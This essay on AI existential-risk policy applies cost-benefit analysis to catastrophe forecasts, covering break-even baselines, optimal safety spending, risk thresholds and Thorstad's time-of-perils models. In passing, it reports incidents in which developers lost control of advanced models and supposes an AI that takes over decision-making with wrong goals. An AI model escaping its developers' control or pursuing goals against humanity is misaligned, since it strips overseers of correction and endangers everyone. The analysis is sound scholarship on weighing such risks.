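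Researchers should publish each person's answers, including the first versions, because group averages can't replace them. When McCaslin and colleagues combined the sixteen-scenario forecasts, they averaged the probabilities of the scenarios and the risks within them separately, and the result implied a 0.94% chance of extinction. The superforecasters' own overall forecasts, after two of them had raised theirs, could have averaged no more than about 0.8%. The combined figure was probably higher because the researchers averaged the probabilities and risks before combining them. However, colleagues may be able to identify someone in a panel of eleven experts from an unusual answer, and people who expect that may be less frank. Removing names and job titles while keeping each person's probabilities together would reduce this problem and still allow every calculation in this section.

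## Which measure do decisions about cost-effectiveness need?

Forecasts of a policy's effect don't settle whether the policy is worth its cost. The usual rule in cost-benefit analysis is to adopt it if the absolute reduction in risk, multiplied by the loss from the catastrophe, exceeds the cost:

(p0 − p1) × L > C

Here C is the cost and L is the loss in money terms, less whatever other dangers would have destroyed later anyway. Since the absolute reduction is the baseline times the relative reduction, r, the rule is the same as

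p0 × r × L > C

Some decisions need only part of this formula.

| Decision | Measure it needs |
|---|---|
| Ranking policies of equal cost against the same catastrophe | Relative reduction |
| Adopting or rejecting one policy | Absolute reduction |
| Choosing between AI and another problem | Absolute reduction |
| Keeping the risk below a limit | Risk with the policy |

When one person ranks two policies of equal cost, the baseline probability p0 and the loss L are the same for both, so only the relative reductions affect the ranking. A testing law that removes 30% of the risk ranks above a licensing law that removes 20%, whether the baseline is 20% or 0.12%. People who disagree greatly about the danger can therefore agree on which law is better, even if some of them think neither is worth having. Relative reductions are not enough to rank policies that address different catastrophes, because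 the baselines and losses then differ too.

### A worked example

Suppose a policy costs $50 billion and removes 10% of the risk. The catastrophe would kill 800 million people, a tenth of humanity, and the government counts each death as a loss of $1 million, so L is $800 trillion. The table applies the rule to the median baselines of the two groups in the 2023 project.

| | Baseline of 20% | Baseline of 0.12% |
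|---|---|---|
| Absolute reduction | 2 points | 0.012 points |
| Cost per percentage point | $25 billion | about $4.2 trillion |
| Expected loss prevented | $16 trillion | $96 billion |
| Benefit divided by cost | 320 | 1.9 |

Both people should accept the policy. A price of $4.2 trillion per percentage point sounds absurd, but a percentage point is worth $8 trillion under these assumptions. (The two groups were forecasting existential catastrophe, which would kill far more than a tenth of humanity, so the example understates the benefit for both.)

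Solving the rule for p0 gives the *break-even baseline*, the lowest baseline at which the policy is worth its cost:

break-even baseline = C/(L × r)

In the example, this is $50 billion divided by $80 trillion, which is 0.0625%, or one in 1,600. Anyone whose baseline is higher should accept the policy, so the two people can agree on it without settling their disagreement.

If the cost rises to $200 billion, the break-even baseline is 0.25%, and only the person whose baseline is 20% should accept. Only that person should accept at any cost between $96 billion and $16 trillion. A government that considers its advisers equally likely to be right would use the average of their estimates of the absolute reduction.

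The baseline also matters when someone has to choose between a cheap policy and a more effective one. Suppose a stricter version of the policy costs $150 billion and removes 15% of the risk. It removes less risk per dollar than the original, but removing the extra 5% of the risk is worth the extra $100 billion if the baseline is above 0.25%. The person who puts the baseline at 20% should therefore choose the stricter version, and the person who puts it at 0.12% should choose the original, although they agree on what share of the risk each version would remove.

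### How much to spend

The example takes the cost as given. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, works out the best amount to spend on safety. In this economic model, AI might kill everyone at the end of a period of about ten years. Money spent on lowering that risk can't go on consumption, so society should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good through safety as it would through consumption. That happens when

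s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of GDP spent on safety, δ is the risk that remains, and V is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. The relative effect is η, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The right-hand side is therefore a relative effect times a risk times a loss, as in the simple rule.

Jones takes V to be 180, because US agencies value a life at about $10 million and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year. If the risk is 1% and the relative effect is 0.01, multiplying them by V implies spending 1.8% of GDP.

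The full calculation accounts for diminishing returns to spending. In the central case, the baseline risk is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The next table shows how the best level of spending varies. Its last column is calculated from Jones's results.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year | Risk after spending | Relative reduction |
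|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% | 33% |
| Baseline of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | 22% |
| Baseline of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | 40% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% | 7% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% | 7% |

People with a higher baseline probability of catastrophe should choose larger relative reductions, because spending more is worthwhile for them. A baseline of 2% is four times a baseline of 0.5%, but the absolute reduction is about seven times as large, at 0.80 percentage points compared with 0.11.

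In Jones's model, the best amount to spend is zero at a baseline of 0.1%. With the central values, Jones's condition gives a break-even baseline of about 0.24%, so someone who puts the baseline at 0.12% would spend nothing, even though the same person should accept the $50 billion policy above. The results differ mainly because safety is much more expensive in Jones's model. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $3 trillion and remove only about 3% of the risk, whereas the policy in the example removes 10% for $50 billion. Nobody has good evidence for either estimate of how much risk the spending would remove.

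To allow for this uncertainty, Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports Jones's conclusion as spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

That conclusion depends on the baselines Jones chose, which were spread evenly between 0% and 2%. Only 6% of the runs had a baseline below 0.12%, so the typical skeptic's view has little weight in the result. The concerned group's view has none, because 20% is far outside the range. When Jones raised the upper limit to 10%, average spending rose to 20.7% of GDP. These results count only people already alive, and giving modest weight to future generations also raised spending sharply.

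### The price of a basis point

Charities have much less money than governments, and some of them consider the price of reducing risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). Zhang (2021), in *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%*, asked about this price on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Zhang was comfortable paying about $100 million to lower existential risk by one basis point, and leaned against paying $1 billion. In 2022 Zhang added that these figures were off the cuff and that there were more reasons to raise them than to lower them.

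The policy in the worked example costs $250 million per basis point at a baseline of 20%, and about $42 billion at 0.12%. The second price is far too high by Zhang's standard, yet the cost-benefit rule favoured the policy at both baselines. A policy can be worth more than it costs and still be a poor choice if the same reduction in risk is available for much less. Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, gives the example of good headphones that might be worth $6,000 to someone who still shouldn't pay that much if an excellent pair costs less than $500.

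| What the price represents | Price per basis point |
|---|---|
| Full value of the lives in the worked example | $80 billion |
| Price at which the work saves living people as cheaply as a good global health charity | $3.5 billion |
| Zhang's figure for projects worth funding | $100 million |
| Price at which the existential risk community's whole budget could remove all the risk | about $5.4 million |

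The second figure comes from a reader's reply to Zhang. The reader counted 7 billion people, so one basis point of extinction risk equals 700,000 deaths on average, and the best charities could save a life for about $5,000. The last figure is Sempere's. A funder choosing between AI safety and malaria nets needs the second kind of price, but a funder already committed to working on existential risk should look for the cheapest basis points available.

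These prices also change as funding grows. A commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* guesses that after tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, further donations might achieve 10 to 100 times less than the first billion did.

A price per basis point is useful only with a baseline. Zhang gives the example of asteroids, for which Toby Ord puts the existential risk this century at about one in a million, or a hundredth of a basis point. At $100 million per basis point, removing that risk would be worth only $1 million. Comparing relative reductions would be misleading here, because even for someone who puts the baseline AI risk at 0.12%, removing 1% of the AI risk reduces total risk 24 times as much as removing half of the asteroid risk.

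An estimate in absolute units can also hide the baseline it depends on. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* defines a microdoom as a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe and estimates, in one simple model, that an extra person working on AI safety averts 49 of them. The model assumes that the risk from AI is above 20%. If the same person removed the same share of a 0.12% risk, they would avert at most 0.3 microdooms. One of the people who replied to Zhang avoided this problem by starting with a baseline and a relative reduction and multiplying them by the value of the lives at stake.

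#### Scale and solvability

80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers, uses a similar product to compare world problems. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* multiplies three factors:

- *Scale* is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. For a catastrophe, this can be the baseline risk.
- *Solvability* is the share of the problem that doubling the current effort would solve, which is a relative reduction. Before 2017, as *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains, it was only a qualitative score.
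- *Neglectedness* is how much an extra dollar or worker adds to the current effort in percentage terms, so it is higher when few resources go to the problem.

Suppose the world spends $100 million a year on reducing a risk, and doubling that spending would cut the risk by 1% of its baseline level. If the baseline is 20%, the extra $100 million removes 0.2 percentage points, at a cost of $5 million per basis point (0.01 percentage points). If the baseline is 0.12%, the cost is about $830 million per basis point.

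80,000 Hours scores each factor so that two extra points mean ten times the impact, then adds the scores. It advises using the totals to compare problems rather than to estimate the impact of one person's work. The comparison still depends on the baseline probability. The difference between 0.12% and 20% is worth 4.4 points, enough to move AI a long way up or down a list of problems.

### Keeping the risk below a limit

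A government might also decide that it will allow a technology only if the risk is below some limit. It then needs to know the risk with the policy, p1. If the limit is t, the policy has to achieve a relative reduction of at least

1 − t/p0

If the highest acceptable risk is 1%, a policy that lowers the risk from 1.5% to 0.75% makes the technology acceptable, but a policy that lowers it from 20% to 10% doesn't, even though it removes more than 13 times as many percentage points.

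Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate how high such a limit should be. They imagine a planner who can allow an AI that takes over decision-making from people and either raises economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year or kills everyone at once. If W0 is the value of the future without this AI, and WA its value if the AI is safe, the planner should accept the gamble when the probability of extinction is below

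1 − W0/WA

The answer depends almost entirely on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The table uses a 3% discount rate, so the planner gives less weight to later years.

| Risk aversion | Highest extinction risk the planner accepts |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | about 0.001% |

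The limit falls so steeply because, when risk aversion is above 1, even unlimited consumption can do only a finite amount of good. Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic. If the median forecasts from 2023 described this one-off risk, the skeptic would allow the AI with risk aversion of 1.5, but the concerned participant would not unless a policy first removed 98.6% of the risk. Both would allow it at 1, and neither would at 2. Two people with the same baseline could therefore disagree about AI development because of their attitudes to risk.

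The limit also depends on what else AI can do. Slides by Jones (2025) summarise an earlier model in which AI raises growth to 10% a year. Society accepts a 33% risk of extinction when risk aversion is 1, but 2% or less when it is 2 or 3. If AI also halves death rates by curing diseases, however, society accepts a risk of about 25% even when risk aversion is 3, because people who would otherwise die of cancer have less to lose by taking the risk.

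Reducing a risk can be valuable even when the risk is worth accepting. With risk aversion of 1, the planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction, but would also give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance. These choices are consistent because consumption grows by 30% a year, which makes up the loss in about seven years.

Policies that achieve the same residual risk can also differ greatly in the benefits they give up. In one of Growiec and Prettner's illustrations, there is a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives, and a 50% chance that it then takes over. If it takes over, there is a 50% chance that its goals are wrong from the start, and if they aren't, a 50% chance that they go wrong later. That makes the risk of doom about 19% and the chance of a safe takeover with very fast growth about 6%. Halving the chance that the AI arrives would halve the risk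 of doom, but would also lower the chance of the good outcome to about 3%. Halving the risk by making the AI's goals more reliable would raise the chance of the good outcome to about 16%. A decision rule based only on residual risk would treat the two policies as equal.

#### What national security experts would accept

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) compares people's estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe with the risk they would accept. The institute surveyed 111 national security practitioners and experts between 30 April and 15 July 2026, and defined a catastrophe as at least 10 million deaths. Forty percent of respondents put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at 5% or more. Among those who gave both a probability and an acceptable level, 61% put the risk at or above their acceptable level.

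If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them put the risk below 5% and still considered it at or above their limit. A low baseline therefore doesn't reliably indicate that someone finds the risk acceptable. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, this limit was the risk respondents would accept for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI. They might have set a different limit for another benefit, such as medical AI.

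The 61% doesn't show how much a policy would have to achieve. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and the limit at 4% needs a policy that removes a fifth of the risk, while someone with the same estimate and a limit of 0.5% needs one that removes nine-tenths. The 61% also includes people whose two answers were equal, and there could be many of them if respondents favoured round numbers. After the survey closed, there were several incidents in which developers lost control of advanced models, and its lead author thinks these would have influenced the results.

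### Are the probabilities reliable enough?

All of these methods need a probability, if only to compare it with a threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't use such numbers at all. Forecasters can usually justify a probability with past cases or a well-tested theory. Insurers have records of car accidents, and astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid impact from thousands of small ones. Neither approach works for human extinction from AI, so they conclude that the published estimates are guesses.

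A forecaster's record on other questions doesn't help much in judging their estimates of very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster is worse. A person with an excellent record might therefore say 1% when the true figure is one in a million, and nobody could detect the error from that record.

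Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that governments owe an explanation to those a policy burdens, such as companies that would lose access to openly released AI models, and that a guess is a poor explanation. They recommend policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk from AI were negligible.

The break-even baseline is a partial reply. A government considering the $50 billion policy needs to know only whether the risk is above 0.0625%, not its exact size. People whose estimates differ by a factor of 167, such as 0.12% and 20%, can agree that it is.

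The reply is weakest when the threshold is very low. A judgement that the risk is above 0.0625% is the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor say no track record can support, because a forecaster who exaggerates small risks would always place the risk above the threshold. The reply works better for an expensive policy with a break-even baseline of, say, 10%, but informed people are then much more likely to disagree about whether the risk is that high.

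The break-even baseline also depends on the policy's effect, which may be as hard to estimate as the danger.

| Assumption about the $50 billion policy | Break-even baseline |
|---|---|
| Removes 10% of the risk | 0.0625% |
| Removes 1% of the risk | 0.625% |
| Removes 0.1% of the risk | 6.25% |
| Removes 10%, and prevents $30 billion of ordinary cybercrime | 0.025% |
| Removes 10%, but adds 0.01 points of new risk | 0.1625% |
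| Is equally likely to lower or raise the risk by 10% | None |

Narayanan and Kapoor's advice applies to the case in the fourth row. If the policy prevented $50 billion of cybercrime, it would pay for itself and the break-even baseline would be zero, so nobody would need a probability of catastrophe to justify it. But a government that adopted only policies of this kind would reject some that are well worth their cost if the risk is even 1%.

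The last two rows concern harm from the policy itself. An added risk of one in 10,000 is enough to make the policy a bad choice for someone whose baseline is 0.12%. If the policy is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same proportion, it isn't justified at any baseline, so greater worry about AI is no reason to adopt it. Harm of this kind is a realistic possibility. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk. Sempere raises a similar doubt about AI safety work, which may have drawn less scrupulous people's attention to how powerful AI could become.

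Uncertainty about harm applies to both sides of the argument. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how they could be confident that restrictions would raise the risk if forecasts about AI are so unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor leave their case for that claim to a later essay. If nobody knows whether a restriction would help or hurt, evidence about its effect is more useful than a better estimate of the baseline risk.

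Another reader questioned whether the baseline means anything. With climate change, what doing nothing would involve is fairly clear, but AI companies try to make their products controllable anyway, so a world without any safety effort is hard to imagine. This is a serious problem for Jones's model, in which the baseline is the risk with no spending on safety. It is less serious when estimating the effect of a particular law, because the baseline can include everything companies would do without the law.

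A very large loss can make the yes-or-no question meaningless, because almost any policy that might help would pass. If L included all the people who might ever live, it could easily be a million times larger, and the break-even baseline would fall below one in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. Counting only people alive today, as Jones does in the central case, avoids the problem and still justifies a great deal of spending at a baseline of 1%.

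The break-even baseline compares total benefits with total costs and doesn't account for who pays, so it doesn't resolve the political argument. A company that loses its business to a licensing law could accept every number in the calculation and still ask why it should pay to protect everyone else. The government could compensate the company, but it would have to raise the money from taxpayers, who may think the risk is far below 0.0625%.

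## How do other risks and later risks change what a reduction is worth?

The cost-benefit rule multiplies the absolute reduction in risk by the loss from the catastrophe. If the catastrophe is human extinction, much of the loss may be the future people would otherwise have had, and that future is worth less if something else is likely to end it. A policy against AI catastrophe therefore achieves its full benefit only if humanity also survives pandemics, nuclear war and the dangers of later centuries.

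### Several risks at once

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk, Toby Ord gives an example in which humanity faces two independent risks, one of 10% and one of 90%. Its chance of surviving both is 90% × 10%, or 9%.

| Change | Chance of survival | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | – |
| Halve the 10% risk | 9.5% | 0.5 points |
| Remove the 10% risk | 10% | 1 point |
| Halve the 90% risk | 49.5% | 40.5 points |
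| Remove the 90% risk | 90% | 81 points |

Halving the 90% risk removes nine times as many percentage points as halving the 10% risk, but it raises the chance of survival 81 times as much. For independent risks,

gain in survival = absolute reduction × chance of surviving everything else

If humanity must survive two independent risks, one of 90% and one of 10%, reducing the larger risk by one percentage point raises the chance of survival by 0.9 points, because humanity escapes the smaller risk nine times in ten. Reducing the smaller risk by one point raises the chance of survival by only 0.1 points, because humanity escapes the larger risk one time in ten.

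At such high levels of risk, the policy with the larger absolute and relative reduction can be the worse choice. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, imagine two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. One policy raises the 4% to 9%, which takes 5 points off a 96% risk. Another raises the 40% to 80%, which takes 40 points off a 60% risk, or two-thirds of it. The first policy is better because it gives humanity a 3.6% chance of surviving both catastrophes (9% × 40%), while the second gives only 3.2% (4% × 80%). The better policy is the one that multiplies the chance of surviving its own catastrophe by more, and the first multiplies it by 2.25 while the second multiplies it by 2.

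People tend to miss how other risks change the value of a reduction. Elga and colleagues asked 783 people in the US to divide an imaginary $100 million among projects against three independent risks. The money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio of survival probability to the reduction that the whole budget would buy. Participants paid reasonable attention to how much the money would reduce each risk, but they spread it too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. Wordings that emphasised survival did not correct this. The researchers suggest showing decision-makers whole packages of projects, each labelled with its effect on the overall risk.

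For most forecasters the correction is small. In an online discussion of the paper, Elga agreed that it makes only a modest difference when humanity has at least a 90% chance of surviving each risk. For someone who puts the AI risk at 20% and all other risks at 1%, cutting the AI risk by one percentage point adds 24% more to the chance of survival than cutting the other risks by one point. That difference is far smaller than the factor of 167 between the two groups' baselines in 2023.

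### The same risk in every century

Later risks can matter much more, because there may be so many later centuries. In *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014), Ord described a simple model in which the value of reducing existential risk is "large, but not overwhelming". The philosopher David Thorstad built on this model in *High risk, low reward* (2023) to argue that pessimism about existential risk weakens the case for reducing it.

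The model assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value, v, that the risk of extinction in every century is the same, r, and that nothing of value follows extinction. (Here r is a probability per century. The relative reduction, which earlier formulas called r, is now f.)

The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two centuries is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future, W, is therefore

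W = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

Multiplying W by 1 − r gives the same series without its first term, so

(1 − r)W = W − v(1 − r)

which rearranges to

W = v(1 − r)/r

If humanity survives this century, it gains the century's value, v, plus a future again worth W. The total is v + v(1 − r)/r, which simplifies to v/r.

Now suppose a policy removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries unchanged. The absolute reduction is f × r. Multiplying it by the value of surviving gives

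f × r × v/r = f × v

If every period carries the same risk, r, of a catastrophe that would end all future value, and each period survived is worth v, then surviving the current period is worth v/r. A policy that removes a fraction f of the current period's risk lowers that risk by f × r, so it is worth f × r × v/r. The r cancels, leaving f × v, so the policy is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. A policy that removes a fixed amount of risk, d, is worth d × v/r, which is smaller when r is larger.

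| | Risk of 1% a century | Risk of 20% a century |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the future, W | 99v | 4v |
| Value of surviving this century, v/r | 100v | 5v |
| Absolute reduction from a 10% cut | 0.1 points | 2 points |
| Value of that 10% cut | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Value of a one-point cut | 1v | 0.05v |

The pessimist expects the policy to remove 20 times as many percentage points as the optimist does, but thinks surviving the century is worth only a twentieth as much. If they agree on the relative effect, they therefore agree on what the policy is worth. The cost-benefit rule still holds in this model, but the loss is now v/r, so the baseline r cancels out. The relative reduction is then enough to decide whether to adopt a policy, and there is no break-even baseline.

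Thorstad emphasises that even removing all of this century's risk is worth only v, far less than the astronomical value some philosophers claim. That is still a lot, since a century of world output at today's level is more than $10,000 trillion, and a tenth of that would pay for the $50 billion policy of the previous section 20,000 times.

A law's value depends on the fraction by which it reduces the total risk of extinction, not just the risk from AI. Suppose AI accounts for 18 of the pessimist's 20 percentage points of risk but only 0.1 of the optimist's 1 point. A law that halves the AI risk removes 45% of the pessimist's total risk and 5% of the optimist's, so it is worth 0.45v to the pessimist and 0.05v to the optimist. They agree that the law halves AI risk, but their estimates of its value still differ by a factor of 9, compared with a factor of 180 for their absolute reductions.

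The economics paper *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a related conclusion about how the risk of death should affect people's patience. In a family line of constant size, children replace the people who die, but extinction would leave no one to replace them. Such a family should therefore discount the future at exactly the rate of extinction risk. People who come to believe that this risk is higher become more impatient and have less reason to invest in preventing extinction. This model also assumes that the risk never changes.

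### Growth and lasting effects

Thorstad also considers cases where each century is worth more than the last, and a policy that cuts the risk in every century instead of only this one. The table uses the paper's formulas to value a 10% relative cut. Where value grows, v is the value of the present century.

| Assumption | Formula | Risk of 1% | Risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every century is worth the same | fv | 0.1v | 0.1v |
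| The tenth century is worth 10 times as much | fv/r | 10v | 0.5v |
| The tenth century is worth 100 times as much | fv(2 − r)/r² | 1,990v | 4.5v |
| Same value, but the cut applies in every century | [f/(1 − f)] × v/r | 11.1v | 0.56v |

In the last three rows, the optimist values the same relative cut far more than the pessimist. Growth makes distant centuries more valuable, and only the optimist expects humanity to reach them. A lasting cut is also worth little to the pessimist, who expects extinction within a few centuries anyway.

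The kind of future may also matter as much as its length. *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that different futures under human control probably vary greatly in value, and looks for choices whose effects could last as long as those of extinction. A policy that improved every later century could be very valuable even if it didn't lower the probability of extinction.

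### The time of perils

All these results depend on the risk staying high, but many people who worry about extinction think humanity is passing through a dangerous period, after which the risk will fall to a low level. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis and traces it to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations acquiring the power to destroy themselves before they learn to control it.

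Suppose the risk falls to 0.1% in every century after this one. Surviving this century is then worth v/0.001, or 1,000v, to both the pessimist and the optimist. A 10% relative cut removes 2 percentage points of risk for the pessimist, which is worth 20v, and 0.1 points for the optimist, which is worth 1v. A cut of one percentage point is worth 10v to both. The absolute reduction again determines the value, as in the ordinary cost-benefit rule.

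If the dangerous period lasts N centuries, and S is the value of the safe future that follows, Thorstad's formula for the value of a relative cut this century is

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × S

The first part is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which cannot exceed v. The rest is the absolute reduction, f × r, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future. The next table applies the formula to a 10% cut, with a later risk of 0.1%.

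| Length of the dangerous period | Risk of 1% a century until then | Risk of 20% a century until then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 1.0v | 20v |
| 2 centuries | 0.99v | 16v |
| 5 centuries | 0.96v | 8.3v |
| 10 centuries | 0.92v | 2.8v |
| 20 centuries | 0.84v | 0.39v |
| 50 centuries | 0.65v | 0.10v |

A long dangerous period barely changes what a reduction is worth for the optimist, but it removes most of the value for the pessimist, who doubts that humanity will survive the period. Thorstad compares a weekend with a 20% chance of dying each day to a year of such days. It makes sense to spend heavily on surviving the weekend, but someone facing the year would do better to enjoy the time left. The value also depends on the risk after the dangerous period. If that risk is 1% instead of 0.1%, the pessimist's value for a two-century period falls from 16v to 1.6v.

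#### Will the risk fall?

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect a large fall and finds none of them strong enough.

Thorstad doubts that the risk would fall far enough if humanity became wiser by learning to act as one. To go from 20% to 0.1%, it would have to fall by a factor of 200. Even for a country with only 5% of the world's population, uniting everyone would make the number of people whose safety the government considers just 20 times as large, and China and India each already contain more than 15%.

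Growing wealth might also reduce the risk. In an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, people gain less from extra consumption as they get richer, so they spend more on safety and the risk eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the risks from AI and engineered diseases come from technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the expense to others.

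Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes this century at about one in 10,000, compared with one in six for total existential risk. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligent machine could take over the Earth but not defeat a few colonists on Mars.

The paper sets aside the reason most relevant to AI policy, that AI itself might end the dangerous period. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that nuclear war threatens humanity for as long as the weapons exist, whereas the arrival of superintelligent AI is a one-time transition that humanity might not survive. A benign superintelligence might then permanently suppress the other dangers. One commenter on Thorstad's 2022 post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* adds that a hostile AI built later would face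 an opponent of similar intelligence with a head start.

This seems the best argument for the time of perils, but it works only if the safety lasts. *Extinction risk and longtermism* concedes that some risk might persist unless the benign AI gained a permanent advantage over its competitors. Even a small risk, if it stays constant, makes very long survival unlikely. A comment titled *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* calculates that with a risk of one in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving a million years is about 10^−43. The commenter finds such pessimism about advanced civilisations implausible and therefore doubts that the risk would stay constant.

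Humans have survived for about 3,000 centuries, which would have been practically impossible at a risk of 20% a century. If the risk is that high now, it must have risen sharply. One commenter on Thorstad's post argued that a later fall would be no more surprising than that rise, while another replied that if sudden changes are rare, we should expect the new level to persist. Neither of these arguments from history is much help in predicting how a particular technology will affect the risk.

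### When the later risk is uncertain

The time of perils hypothesis, on which later risk falls to near zero, can dominate the calculation even for someone who is not confident in it. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes this its main objection, arguing that Thorstad's conclusion holds only if the probability of near-zero later risk is essentially zero. Another reply cites the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that when the right discount rate is uncertain, the lowest plausible rate determines the value of the distant future.

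The next table gives the value of a 10% cut for people who are unsure whether the present risk will last forever or fall to 0.1% after this century.

| Probability that the risk will fall | Risk of 1% now | Risk of 20% now | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1v | 0.1v | 1 |
| 0.5% | 0.10v | 0.20v | 1.9 |
| 5% | 0.15v | 1.1v | 7.6 |
| 50% | 0.55v | 10v | 18 |
| 100% | 1v | 20v | 20 |

If the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival is 5%, the pessimist already values the policy more than seven times as much as the optimist. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests 5% or 10% for this chance. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, its author answered that the figure was a subjective judgement. For the pessimist in the table, choosing 50% rather than 0.5% changes the policy's value by a factor of 50, so this judgement may matter more than the forecasts of AI risk that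 researchers collect.

Several critics also point out that survival is evidence of safety. If humanity survives another ten centuries, the risk was probably lower than people had feared, so forecasts for later centuries should be lower than the forecast for this one. This is correct, but it does not restore the value of an absolute cut. Suppose our world is equally likely to be fragile, with a 40% risk every century, or sturdy, with a 0.1% risk. The average risk is about 20% this century but 0.3% after ten centuries of survival, because by then the world is almost certainly sturdy. The average falls as it would in a time of perils, although the risk never changes in either world.

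A 10% cut is worth 0.1v in both the fragile world and the sturdy one, so it is worth 0.1v overall. Multiplying the average absolute reduction of 2 percentage points by the average value of survival, about 500v, would give 10v, which is a hundred times too much. This calculation is wrong because it combines the danger, nearly all of which is in the fragile world, with the future value, nearly all of which is in the sturdy one. A commenter on Thorstad's post warns against "borrowing" from both worlds in this way. The large values in the table above come only from worlds that are dangerous now and safe later.

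Thorstad mostly answered critics in the comments by asking for explicit models. A lasting chance of survival requires the risk to keep falling quickly, and Thorstad wants to know what would make it do so. It is fair to ask this of anyone who claims that reducing the risk is astronomically valuable, but a lack of good models doesn't justify giving the time of perils a probability near zero.

### Counting only people alive now

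Later centuries don't affect the calculation if it counts only people alive now, since those people will be dead by then with or without an AI catastrophe. The $50 billion example and Jones's central estimate of how much to spend on safety both counted deaths this way. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be worthwhile for its benefits to living people alone, and that the model does little to weaken the case for that work.

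Other dangers in the coming decades still reduce the benefit slightly. Growiec and Prettner show that a purely selfish person adds the probability of extinction to the ordinary risk of death. Someone with a 2.5% chance of dying each year can expect about 40 more years. If other causes of extinction add a risk of 1% a century, that falls to 39.8 years, and if they add 20%, it falls to 36.7. The pessimist and the optimist therefore put almost the same value on surviving AI. If one of them expects a policy to remove 20 times as many percentage points of risk as the other does, the policy is worth nearly 20 times as much to that person.

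Ordinary discounting has a similar effect. At 3% a year, a benefit a century from now counts for about 5% as much as the same benefit today, so a government that discounts future lives at that rate can mostly ignore what happens after 2126.

The later risk also doesn't matter when one person ranks two policies that reduce the same risk only in this century, because surviving the century leads to the same future under either policy. It matters if one of them, such as a treaty, would keep working after that.
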